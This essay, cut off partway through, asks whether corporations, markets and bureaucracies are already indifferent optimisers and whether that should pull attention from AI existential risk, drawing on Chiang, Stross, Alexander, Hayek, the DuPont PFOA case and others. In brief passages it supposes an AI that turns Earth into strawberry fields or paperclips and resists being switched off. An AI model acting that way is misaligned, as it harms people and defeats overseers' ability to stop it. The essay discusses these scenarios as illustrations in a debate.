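# Do markets and bureaucracies already override human interests, and should that turn attention away from AI existential risk?

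## The argument and the terms it uses

Corporations, markets and bureaucracies have great power over how people live, and no single person chooses what they do. Some critics of the current worry about artificial intelligence (AI) argue that these institutions are already what people fear in a future AI, powerful and indifferent to human welfare. They see the fear of AI as either a disguised description of these institutions or a distraction from them. Their main opponents come from the rationalist community, the writers and readers around the website LessWrong and related blogs, who did much to develop the case that AI could cause human extinction. The rationalists answer that a machine far more capable than any person would be a different kind of danger from any company or government office. A third group thinks that AI and these institutions pose the same danger.

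### A strawberry field and a chemical plant

In 2017 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave an interviewer an example of how AI could go wrong. Someone gives an AI the job of picking strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to do the job better, and eventually finds that it can get the most strawberries by destroying civilisation and turning the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Nobody asked for that and the AI has no malice, but human extinction is a side effect of its goal. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), retells the example as a description of technology companies.

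A firm can do something comparable on a smaller scale when harm is profitable. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstruct one such decision from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits against DuPont, the American chemical company. In May 1984 the heads of nine business units met to discuss PFOA, a chemical the company used to make Teflon. Company scientists already knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. They had now found it in tap water near the company's plant in West Virginia. The executives could have stopped using PFOA, or kept using it and burned the waste. Instead they carried on as before, and production more than doubled.

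The sums explain why. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all at 1984 values. Against this Shapira and Zingales set the harm, which they estimate at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearby and leaving out all damage to the environment. For society as a whole the incinerator was a bargain. For a shareholder the calculation was different, because what mattered was the penalty the company could expect:

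install the incinerator only if its cost < p × S

Here p is the chance, in the executives' view, that the company would be caught and made to pay, and S is the size of the penalty. The inequality does not include the $369 million. The penalties DuPont paid between 1997 and 2017 come to about $100 million when discounted to 1984, because money due decades later counts for little in a present decision. The incinerator was therefore worth its $18.8 million cost only if p was above about 19%.

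This reconstruction has gaps. Shapira and Zingales cannot confirm what odds the executives had in mind, though they find it hard to imagine odds above 19%, given how little enforcement there was then and how many unlikely events it took to expose the company. The calculation also sets damage to DuPont's reputation at zero. The documents show that managers were unsure how bad the effects were and chose not to find out, but they contain no clear evidence that anyone consciously decided to hurt the neighbours.

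### Terms

Economists call the $369 million an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. DuPont and the buyers of Teflon agreed on a price, but the people who drank the water had no part in the deal and did not know about it for decades.

The plant and the strawberry AI are both optimisers. An optimiser is any process that keeps selecting whatever scores higher on some measure, whether or not it has intentions. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) lists others in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a reply to Chiang from the rationalist side: evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money, and politics for electability. An indifferent system selects its actions by some criterion other than human welfare, such as profit or compliance with a rule.

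A company can be indifferent in this sense without being ignorant. Alexander's example is Facebook, whose employees know perfectly well that offline friendships matter, but whose incentives give it no reason to act on that knowledge. In a harsher case, DuPont moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit after a rat study pointed to birth defects, but did not tell the nearby towns.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people it affects want or need. AI researchers use the word mostly for machines, but it applies just as well to firms. The DuPont case shows that a system can be well aligned with one group and badly aligned with another. If the reconstruction is right, the 1984 decision served the shareholders.

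A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition that explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". A critic who calls corporations superintelligences is therefore using the word more loosely than Bostrom did. The critic may still be right about the danger, because excluding companies from the definition does not show that they are any safer than a superintelligence.

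Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A conventional world war would not qualify, because humanity could recover. The definition does not mention machines, so a government could also be an existential risk. The *Existential risk* page on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction.

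### The argument in four steps

Critics usually make their case in essays and interviews, and rarely as a list of premises. Laid out in order, it goes like this:

1. Existing systems, meaning markets, corporations and bureaucracies, select for something other than human welfare.
2. Existing systems already do great harm.
3. The danger from superintelligence is speculative, or it is a picture of those same systems.
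4. So attention should move from superintelligence to existing systems.

Step 1 makes a claim about what drives a system but not about the results. A baker who cares only about profit may still sell good bread at a fair price, because customers can go elsewhere. To show that such a motive leads to great harm, one has to show that the usual checks fail. Shapira and Zingales name three checks on companies (lawsuits, regulation and reputation), and their article examines how all three failed at once. They do not claim to know how often this happens. They also cite a 2022 survey that asked leading financial economists whether profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities; 47% said no and 30% said yes. Step 2 is therefore more open to dispute than critics tend to assume, at least for corporations.

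A more recent example comes from internal documents at Meta, the owner of Facebook, which Reuters reported on in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes reprint the article under *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In one document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements. Another listed its income from the legally riskiest of those advertisements as $3.5 billion every six months. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and that it fights scams aggressively. The comparison is the same kind as DuPont's, except that Meta itself wrote down both numbers.

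Step 3 joins two claims with an "or", and they need separate handling. One is that the danger is speculative, meaning that the evidence for it is thin, though it could still be real. The other is that the danger is a picture of existing systems, which would explain why people came to believe in it. Chiang has defended a version of each, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. In the magazine he argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. In the interview he suggested that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. If his argument about what machines can do is right, there is less to fear, but his explanation of people's fears could be entirely correct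 even if the machines are dangerous.

Step 4 also needs two premises that steps 1 to 3 do not establish. The first, the distraction claim, is that concern about existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms, meaning the discrimination, job loss and unaccountable decisions that AI and the institutions deploying it already cause. This is an empirical claim about journalists, funders and legislators. The second premise is that attention moved from existential risk to present harms would do more good there.

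### Three conclusions

"Attention should move" is vague, and people who accept the argument reach different conclusions. Some conclude that the fear of AI is mistaken. Others say only that the fear should rank lower, though it may be sound. Still others conclude that institutions and AI are a single problem.

Writers on this question slide between different claims. *Strawberry Fields Forever*, a short piece from the technology publisher O'Reilly, answers Musk's strawberry example with a real strawberry farm in what is now Silicon Valley. The farmer lost it when the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, a property investor ended up with the land, and it became a parking lot. Within a few lines, the piece then claims that fears of AI are really fears of ourselves, that nobody can solve the AI problem without solving the human one, and that the AI problem is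 irrelevant if the human one goes unsolved. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Readers also disagreed about what Chiang's essay implied for AI risk. Alexander took it as an attempt to prove that fears of AI are absurd. In the comments under his reply, one reader objected that the essay was about capitalism and gave no argument against AI being dangerous. Another proposed worrying about both. A third pointed out that companies that want money above all are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so a complaint about capitalism is already a complaint about AI risk.

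A made-up case shows how much each conclusion requires beyond steps 1 and 2. Suppose a town has a chemical plant beside it and an old dam in the hills above. The plant's managers select for profit, and the plant's waste makes people ill, so both steps hold. An engineer reports that the dam may have a crack.

Dirty water in the river is no evidence about the concrete, so it doesn't show that she is mistaken. (Alexander makes the same point by noting that people may call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody thought this bore on whether black holes exist.) It also doesn't show that the dam should wait. If forty inspectors already work on the plant and none on the dam, and a flood would drown everyone, the next inspector may well do more good at the dam. The two problems may also be unrelated. If shifting rock caused the crack, the townspeople could reform the plant completely and still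 drown. If instead the plant's owner built the dam and saved money on the cement, the two do look like one problem, but only because of a new fact about the dam that steps 1 and 2 did not contain.

### What "subordinate" can mean

People who make this argument often say that humans are already subordinate to markets or corporations. "Subordinate" can mean that a system is indifferent to people, that it harms them, or that it controls them, and any of these can occur without the others. A baker who cares only about profit is indifferent to his customers but still does them good. A doctor in 1800 who bled a feverish patient was harming someone she cared about. A guardian controls a child's money and may spend all of it on the child.

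Indifference, harm and control each require different evidence. One can test for indifference by asking what would change if the harm grew and the payoff stayed the same. If PFOA had caused ten times as much disease with no change in the expected penalty, the shareholder's calculation in 1984 would have come out the same. One can test for harm by comparing how people fare with the system and without it, or with a realistic alternative such as the incinerator. Control depends on whether people could change or stop the system if they tried.

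On that last test the DuPont record is mixed. For decades the neighbours could do nothing because they did not know what was in their water. Then a farming family whose cattle had died sued, and the lawsuit uncovered the documents. The company stopped using PFOA by 2013 and in 2017 settled some 3,500 claims for about $670 million. This took far too long, and Shapira and Zingales think it depended heavily on luck, but people outside the company did eventually make it pay. The strawberry AI is permanently indifferent, harmful and beyond anyone's control. Evidence that corporations are indifferent or harmful does not by itself show that people have permanently lost control of them.

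### The main positions

Some critics, including Chiang, hold that people who fear superintelligence are really describing the corporation, and the novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AI", meaning artificial goal-seekers that run at human speed. Some social scientists instead class markets, bureaucracies and language models (the programs behind chatbots) together as social technologies, or systematic ways of organising relations among people. Advocates of putting present harms first rely heavily on the distraction claim, that concern about existential risk draws attention away from those harms. The rationalists argue that a superintelligence could outthink and outpace the people who now keep institutions in check. Those who see institutions and AI as a single problem point to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and state as AI replaces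 the human work on which these depend.

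## Corporations as machines that pursue profit without judgement

Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the 1950s, towards the end of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that his warnings about machines also applied to organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings. He argued that such an organisation is a machine, and that it matters little that its parts are flesh and blood. His examples were bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations.

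Wiener took his warnings from old stories. In "The Monkey's Paw" a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum from his son's employer, as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener thought a decision-making machine that couldn't learn would grant requests just as literally. A machine that could learn reminded him more of the genie in the bottle, since nothing would oblige it to decide as people would. He thought organisations posed both dangers too.

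Wiener worried about both machines and the organizations he compared to them. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined a "governing machine" that would predict and steer whole populations. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He worried that a group of people would use it to control everyone else, or that politicians would rule by techniques as indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. Later critics make the same comparison, but the idea that fear of machines is a mistake did not come from Wiener.

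### Chiang's argument about insight

Chiang was puzzled that Musk's strawberry-picking AI could supposedly solve problems that no human can, yet never stop to ask whether its current plan is a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. He calls this ability insight, a term from psychology, where a patient with insight recognises their own illness. He then realised that machines without insight are already everywhere, and that "we just call them corporations".

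Chiang accepts that the people who run corporations have insight, but he argues that capitalism doesn't reward managers for using it. They gradually lose it because the job requires them to replace their own idea of what is good with whatever the market decides. In one of his examples, Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. The company presented this as disrupting the car loan industry. Chiang calls it predatory lending, and he thinks only technology entrepreneurs could regard disruption as good in itself.

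If companies lack insight, governments have to oversee them, but Chiang wrote in 2017 that the internet was almost entirely unregulated. People who predict an AI catastrophe usually assume that nobody will be able to switch the AI off, which reminded Chiang of the start-up founder who asks only who is going to stop him.

These likenesses lead Chiang to accuse technologists of projection. He argues that Bill Gates and Elon Musk expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they behaved that way themselves. He considers a more cynical explanation, that Google and Facebook spread fear of AI to distract people from what they do with users' data. He rejects it because Mark Zuckerberg would then have given the loudest warnings, and Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang concludes that the fears are probably genuine, but that they reflect "the inability of technologists to conceive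 of moderation as a virtue".

His remedies are mild, and he does not want to abolish capitalism. He wants companies to have the kind of wake-up call a person gets from friends or a therapist, and to see that a bigger market share is no reason to ignore everything else. He also objects that Google, Facebook and Amazon escape antitrust action because they don't raise prices for consumers.

The wake-up call seems too easy a solution to the problem Chiang describes. He argues that markets do not reward managers who use their judgement. If he is right, a company whose managers do wake up will do worse in the market.

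### How harm can pay when nobody wants it

A hypothetical factory can treat its waste for $10 million a year or pour it into a river for free. Using the river adds $10 million to its annual profit but does $15 million of damage a year, spread evenly across 1.5 million people downstream. Each of them loses $10 a year, and society as a whole is $5 million worse off.

Nobody sues over $10, because if a claim costs $500 in fees and lost working time, even someone certain to win ends up $490 poorer. In principle the residents could pay the factory to stop. At $8 each they would raise $12 million, more than the factory saves by dumping, and every resident would still be $2 better off. But someone would have to find 1.5 million people and collect the money, and each resident does best by letting the others pay, so the deal never happens even though it would benefit everyone.

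Suppose the factory also has nine rivals that make the same product. All ten dump their waste, and each sells 10 million units a year at a profit of $1 a unit. Treating the waste costs $1 a unit, so a factory that does it makes no profit, and if it raises its price by $1, its customers go elsewhere. Its owners can then replace the manager or sell to a competitor who will go back to using the river. If three of the ten managers treat their waste out of conscience, a few years later the industry may consist of seven factories, all of them dumping, although nobody set out to favour ruthless managers.

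A factory can pollute a river without anyone involved wanting it dirty. The manager wants to keep the factory open. The customer picks the cheaper of two identical products. The pension fund that owns the shares also holds shares in a thousand other companies, and its staff have never heard of the river. Several of these people might happily pay a little to have it clean.

A law or a joint lawsuit can stop the dumping. If a law makes all ten factories treat their waste, each factory's costs rise by a dollar a unit and none loses ground to another. If a court lets the residents pool their claims, 1.5 million claims of $10 become one claim of $15 million, which is worth a lawyer's time. The harm lasts only where such checks are missing or weak. It can also happen without private owners, since the director of a state factory who is promoted for the tonnes it produces has the same reason to use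 the river. Some commenters on *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* made a similar objection to singling out corporations.

Share prices also put pressure on companies to grow. A speaker interviewed by Salon (2026) explains that a share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay more for a company that is growing and far less once it stops. A hypothetical firm that earns $100 million a year might be worth $3 billion while investors expect growth and $1 billion once they don't. A chief executive who decides that the firm is big enough would cost its owners $2 billion. Even an executive who could imagine moderation would face this loss, although Chiang blames the pursuit of growth on people who cannot imagine it.

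### AI as a management consultant

Chiang's later work takes competition more seriously. In a May 2023 New Yorker essay, he compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey. *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (Mason, 2023) quotes his argument that companies hire consultants partly to escape blame, since bosses who want to do something unpopular can say they followed independent expert advice. Companies can already use AI in the same way, by saying they did what "the algorithm" told them to, even though they commissioned it. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes him saying that people should ask how to keep AI from becoming another McKinsey.

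He did not think that building a well-behaved AI would be enough. Someone could start a consultancy that gave only socially useful advice, but the biggest companies would keep hiring McKinsey because its advice would do more for shareholders. They would choose their AI the same way. A developer who builds a well-behaved AI is therefore at a disadvantage, like a factory that cleans up when its competitors don't.

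Chiang's view of the danger also changed in the 2023 essay. In 2017 he treated the fear of AI mainly as a clue to the people who had it. By 2023 he held that AI is dangerous to the extent that it increases the power of capitalism. Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024) reproduces the passage in which he described his doomsday scenario as corporations using AI to destroy the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholder value. He also applied the off-switch problem to capitalism, which he called the machine that will do whatever it takes to keep people from turning it off, most effectively by stopping them from considering alternatives. He remained unconvinced that an AI would develop goals of its own and resist being switched off. His demands had also become more political. Pixel Envy's *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey* quotes his view that everyone should try to be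 a Luddite, in the sense of caring more about economic justice than about the private accumulation of capital.

### Slow AI and emergent goals

Stross gave his talk on corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs in December 2017, at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. Boing Boing (2017) grouped him with Chiang as someone who thinks technology bosses project their fears of their own companies onto computers, and Stross does call Musk's alarm "curiously mirror blind". But he mostly uses the comparison to forecast what AI will do, while Chiang uses it to cast doubt on the fear of AI. Companies have existed for centuries, so their history may show how artificial goal-seekers behave.

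When an audience member asked Stross whether he meant this literally, he answered "almost literally". He referred to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Stross sees a company as such a room with many people in it, and he doesn't think it matters much whether people or software follow the rules.

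Stross says every company has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and an implicit one, which is revenue. A company that brings in no money goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. Companies usually earn money by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they change their surroundings instead, as car makers did when they lobbied for laws and town plans that favoured cars. He calls the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries together a "paperclip maximiser", after the imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. He says this one kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars.

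Stross also uses cars as his example of regulation that works, crediting it with seat belts and crumple zones. He thinks regulators fail for two main reasons. Agencies recruit from the industry they supervise, because few other people understand it, and the recruits keep helping their old colleagues. Rules also arrive late. The European Union's rule on website cookies took effect in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. He expects this delay to be worse with software, which changes faster than a company does.

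His forecasts included political propaganda aimed at individual voters, apps that keep getting better at addicting their users, and fake video that almost anyone could make within a decade. None of them involves a superintelligence. He dismisses the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will transform the world, as Christianity in disguise. That argument is independent of the one about corporations. In a November 2023 talk, reported in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), he was still criticising what he called the "Rationalist obsession".

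The computer scientist Danny Hillis goes further than either writer. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) argues that corporations and nation states are already intelligences that far exceed people in some respects and fall short of them in others. He says they have developed goals that nobody gave them, and that these do not quite match what the founders, shareholders, employees or customers want. To explain why nobody is in charge, he cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. As he puts it, a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls, and no single person has as many as Google. This is a good reason to doubt that a chief executive can steer a huge company in detail, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can stop one, because an off switch needs only two states.

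Hillis also describes employees who still have their judgement but can't use it, unlike the managers in Chiang's account, who lose theirs. An employee could once ignore a company policy that made no sense or was unkind. Now the policy is often in the software, and the employee can't solve the customer's problem even if she wants to.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected during the same discussion that people had, on average, become healthier and safer as corporations and nation states developed alongside industrialisation. She saw no reason in principle why corporations' goals had to conflict with those of individuals. Hillis replied that this depends on the balance of power. He said people are not powerless, but technology has lately done more to help large companies coordinate than to help individuals influence them. His position is much more cautious than the claim that humans are already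 subordinate.

In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) predicted thinking machines that would be smarter than people and would make even smarter machines, and he looked to governments and corporations for a precedent. He does not doubt that these machines will come, but he would like people to work out how to control corporations before they design rules for hypothetical machines, partly because he thinks controlling corporations ought to be easier.

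### Alexander's reply

Alexander accepts that corporations resemble the AI that people fear, since he counts both as optimisers. He objects only to Chiang's claim that the resemblance makes the fear absurd. His best comparison is with fusion power, because stars and fusion plants share a mechanism, as corporations and AI do. Stars show that fusion works, so it would be backwards to call them the real fusion plants and conclude that nobody will ever build one on Earth.

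If corporations are capable systems that pursue a goal without regard for people, they are some evidence that such systems can exist. The evidence is limited because a corporation consists of people who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and a machine might be quite different.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, is reluctant to say that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient very well. He describes amateurs who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must unconsciously hate them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. He also shows that the accusation is easy to make, because anyone can find a resemblance between a person's life and their beliefs, whether those beliefs are true or false. By the same reasoning, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar who drew money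 away from the humanities, and Watson and Crick pictured DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together.

Alexander also thinks Chiang is wrong that the worry about superintelligence started in Silicon Valley. He traces it to Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, and says that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. He adds that many Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, and some terrible things have happened in Hollywood, but nobody concludes that global warming is a projection of Hollywood's sins.

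The charge of projection matters only to people who believe in the danger because Musk does. If he got the idea from his own habits in business, his word is weaker evidence. Someone who has read the arguments and found them convincing still has the same reasons to believe them.

As a commenter pointed out at the time, Alexander's reply removes one argument against the danger from AI but gives no evidence that the danger is real. Chiang could still be right for some other reason.

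### Whether Chiang needed to prove anything about AI

The readers who told Alexander that the essay was about capitalism had a point about the form of its argument. Chiang can say that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous without assuming anything about AI. Similarly, a doctor doesn't have to be an expert on aviation to tell a patient who dreads plane crashes that smoking is more likely to kill him.

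This is a fair reading of most of the essay, including the parts about managers, Uber and antitrust. But Chiang also makes claims about AI that do need support. He writes that the fears, though genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and he tells readers not to worry about Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

Part of his argument is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. A commenter under Alexander's reply answered that this argument is self-defeating, because if a superintelligence could take any form, there is no reason to assume that most forms are safe. Another pointed out that a harmless mathematician in one laboratory would not stop somebody else from building something dangerous.

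Chiang also thinks a superintelligence ought to have the insight to realise that covering the planet with strawberries is in nobody's interest. His own account of corporations counts against this. Corporations employ thousands of people who have insight, yet by his description they still pursue profit without judgement. A system can evidently contain a lot of good judgement that has no effect on its goals.

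Chiang's remaining argument rested on the state of the technology in 2017. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had just become the world's best Go player by playing against itself for a matter of days. Chiang was unimpressed, because its techniques were no use for physical tasks and a robot that could walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs was still a long way off. His example of a program that excels at one game is now out of date as a guide to AI in general. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* argues that AI became general with large language models, which can perform arbitrary tasks, including some that their training never covered. His remark about eggs concerns robots, though, and fluency with language is little evidence of physical skill.

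Chiang's later doubts about an intelligence explosion also face a more direct test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, believes that an AI able to build its own successor could arrive within two years, possibly sooner. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, compares such an AI to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without any outside technology. This does not refute Chiang, because it is a claim about what could happen, Clark's company is trying to build such systems, and he acknowledges that no technology of that kind has ever existed.

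In the same newsletter, Clark discusses slowing AI down to give humanity more time, which counts against the claim that technologists cannot conceive of moderation. But he adds the condition "if it was possible", and the manager of the factory on the river could attach the same condition to treating the waste.

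## Markets and bureaucracies as impersonal systems for processing information

Chiang and Stross start from corporations, which have owners who want a profit and managers who can be blamed. Another version of the argument does not depend on owners or managers. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) claimed that the Singularity had already happened and that people call it the industrial revolution.

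The idea of a Singularity owes much to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Shalizi went through what people expected of such an event and found all of it in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not foresee where it would lead. It upended how people lived and thought. It also brought "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing", by which he meant the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, public or private. (Both had worried earlier writers. Karl Polanyi wrote the classic history of the self-regulating market, and Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life deadeningly uniform.)

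According to Shalizi, these systems treat people as disposable, including the people whose minds and bodies they consist of, and have an implacable drive to expand. He was not happy with the word "drive", but "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too human for systems that calculate endlessly without being intelligent in any ordinary sense.

Shalizi introduced this short blog post as a "semi-crank pet notion" and did not explain how a market or a bureaucracy processes information. The political scientist Henry Farrell has since supplied much of that explanation. He also dropped Shalizi's claim that the transformation was over by 1918. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell writes that people are still living through it and that AI is its latest stage.

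### Shoggoths

The idea reached a wider audience when Farrell and Shalizi (2023) applied it to language models in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an article for The Economist. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in a horror story by H. P. Lovecraft, artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. People in the AI industry had started to draw language models as shoggoths wearing a smiling mask, to suggest that there is something alien behind the friendly chatbot. Farrell and Shalizi answered that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, namely the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy.

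Farrell (2023) writes in *Shoggoths amongst us* that before the modern era people mostly dealt with people they knew. They bought from neighbours and paid tribute to a landlord they could at least recognise. Life was familiar but very limited, and someone might have been unable to work with a person from a village twenty miles away. Markets, bureaucracies and mass democracy allowed millions of strangers to cooperate, but people came to depend on systems that no individual can understand. They tend to notice this when they lose a job to a distant economic change or are outvoted.

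If democracy is a shoggoth too, the word must refer to size and impersonality rather than a bad aim, because most readers approve of democracy and nobody runs it for profit. This makes it easier to show that existing systems are indifferent to individuals, since almost any institution that serves millions of people will be. It also makes indifference a weaker complaint, since most people are glad to have a national vaccination programme, which is indifferent in the same sense.

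### What a price leaves out

Farrell's account of markets comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that an economy depends on knowledge that nobody holds in full. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows about a flat that has just come free. Most of this knowledge never appears in statistics, and much of it is out of date within days, so a central planner could not collect it all in time.

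Hayek thought that prices let people adjust to events they know nothing about, and his example was tin. Suppose an instrument maker would pay up to $40,000 for a tonne of tin, a toy maker up to $30,000, and a mender of cooking pots in a poor district up to $20,000. Three tonnes are for sale at $18,000 each, so each of them buys one. Then a mine on another continent floods and only two tonnes arrive. Sellers raise the price, and once it passes $20,000 the pot mender stops buying. The two tonnes go to the buyers who will pay the most, although neither has heard of the mine and no official has given an order.

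Hayek called this a marvel. He stressed that users of tin do not need to know why it has become scarce, because the price gives them the one fact they need. The price leaves out the pot mender's reasons for his $20,000 limit as well. He may have little need of tin, or he may need it badly but have customers who cannot pay more, and the market treats him the same way in both cases. The price also omits harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. A carbon tax adds the harm from emissions to the price of fuel, but only a government can impose one.

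Hayek knew that people suffer from this but did not think it made the market unjust. *Hayek on Social Justice* reprints an extract from his later book *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, in which he admits that the way a market shares out benefits and burdens would often be very unjust if somebody had decided on it. He concludes that the result "can be neither just nor unjust", because nobody intended or foresaw it, and that people who complain of injustice are treating society as if it were a person. He defends the market because it has greatly improved everyone's chances, even though it also leads to some failures that the losers did nothing to deserve.

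Hayek and Farrell both think that the market has no intentions and cannot care about anyone, but they disagree about how much this should trouble people.

Hayek's argument depends heavily on the word "foreseen". *Is Social Justice a Mirage?*, an essay on his critique in a 2023 collection, raises the claim he has to answer, that rules can be unjust when they predictably favour some groups over others. If pot menders lose out in every shortage and everyone knows it, then the people who keep the rules have made a choice that can be judged, though they may have a good defence of it, such as Hayek's. Hayek also says that individuals' conduct within a market can be just or unjust, so his argument does not excuse DuPont's executives.

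### What a category leaves out

Farrell's account of bureaucracies relies on the anarchist social scientist James Scott, author of *Seeing Like a State*. Scott argued that officials could not tax or organise a population through local knowledge, which was rich but different in every village, so they replaced it with a small set of categories. These made people "legible", meaning that a distant official could read their situation from a form.

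Suppose a woman picks fruit for eleven weeks a year and looks after her sick father all year round. A neighbour could explain her situation in a minute, but the benefits form only allows her to be either "employed" or "a carer". Each summer she becomes employed and loses her carer's payment, although her father needs just as much help then. The clerk can see that this is wrong, but the form has no box for someone who is both.

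The same form also protects her. The clerk has to treat her like everyone else in her category, whereas a landlord in the old village could have refused to help because he disliked her family. Farrell says such categories made decisions somewhat less arbitrary, and that Scott himself thought large liberal democracies could not do without them. Scott's worst cases came mostly from governments that could impose their simplified picture on people who had no way to object, and false harvest figures in Maoist China helped cause a famine.

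Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who helped found AI, explained why people put up with these losses. A person can take in only a small part of a complicated world and usually has to settle for a choice that is good enough. Markets and organisations process much of the information that individuals can't, and Simon described both as vast distributed computers.

*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) retells how Simon once tested this comparison on his own family. In January 1956, he and his colleague Allen Newell had written Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but their computer had not arrived. So they copied the program onto index cards and handed them out to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one small routine or supplied one piece of memory when another card called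 for it, and together they proved the theorems. Simon thought they deserved no more credit for the proofs than the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates leads through a geometry problem by asking questions.

### Who gained from the grading of grain

Prices and categories both discard information, and the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago clearly shows whom this loss harms. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) take the example from the historian William Cronon in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in May.

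A national market in grain needed standard grades, so that a buyer in New York could order wheat without travelling to inspect it. The grades helped honest traders. But each grade was broad, and the owners of the grain elevators, the big warehouses that bought and stored the crop, took advantage of this by mixing just enough good grain into a poorer batch to lift it into the higher grade.

An invented example shows where the money came from. Wheat is scored from 0 to 100 for quality. Wheat scoring 80 or more is grade one and sells at $1 a bushel, and wheat scoring 60 to 79 is grade two and sells at 80 cents. One farmer brings 1,000 bushels that score 90, and another brings 1,000 that score 70. The elevator owner mixes them into 2,000 bushels that score 80. The last column of the table shows what happens if the price instead rises one cent for each point of quality.

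| | Score | Value with two grades | Value at one cent a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better wheat, 1,000 bushels | 90 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Poorer wheat, 1,000 bushels | 70 | $800 | $900 |
| The mixture, 2,000 bushels | 80 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Gain from mixing | | $200 | $0 |

The elevator owner earns $200 by mixing the loads, which adds nothing to the wheat. The grades don't record how far each load is above the minimum for its grade, and the owner's whole gain comes from that missing information. Each farmer receives $100 less than under the finer scale, but neither can easily prove the loss because both loads received the correct grade and the correct price for that grade. According to Farrell and Shalizi, the real farmers felt that somebody was stealing from them but found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical and was difficult to explain.

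The case does not quite fit an account in which nobody is to blame. Nobody needed a bad motive to invent broad grades, but the elevator owners saw what the grades allowed and used it for profit, the motive Chiang complains of. Discarding a fact only creates an opportunity, and the elevator owners could take this one because they handled everybody's grain.

Sometimes a loss of information hurts almost everyone. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) gives the example of central banks before 2008. The banks tracked the financial economy through a few key variables, which looked stable, and paid little attention to the housing market, where the crisis was building.

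### Decisions that nobody answers for

People harmed by such a system usually look for someone to complain to, but this often fails. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies (2024) explains this failure through "accountability sinks", systems that hand decisions over to a complicated rule book or a set of standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake.

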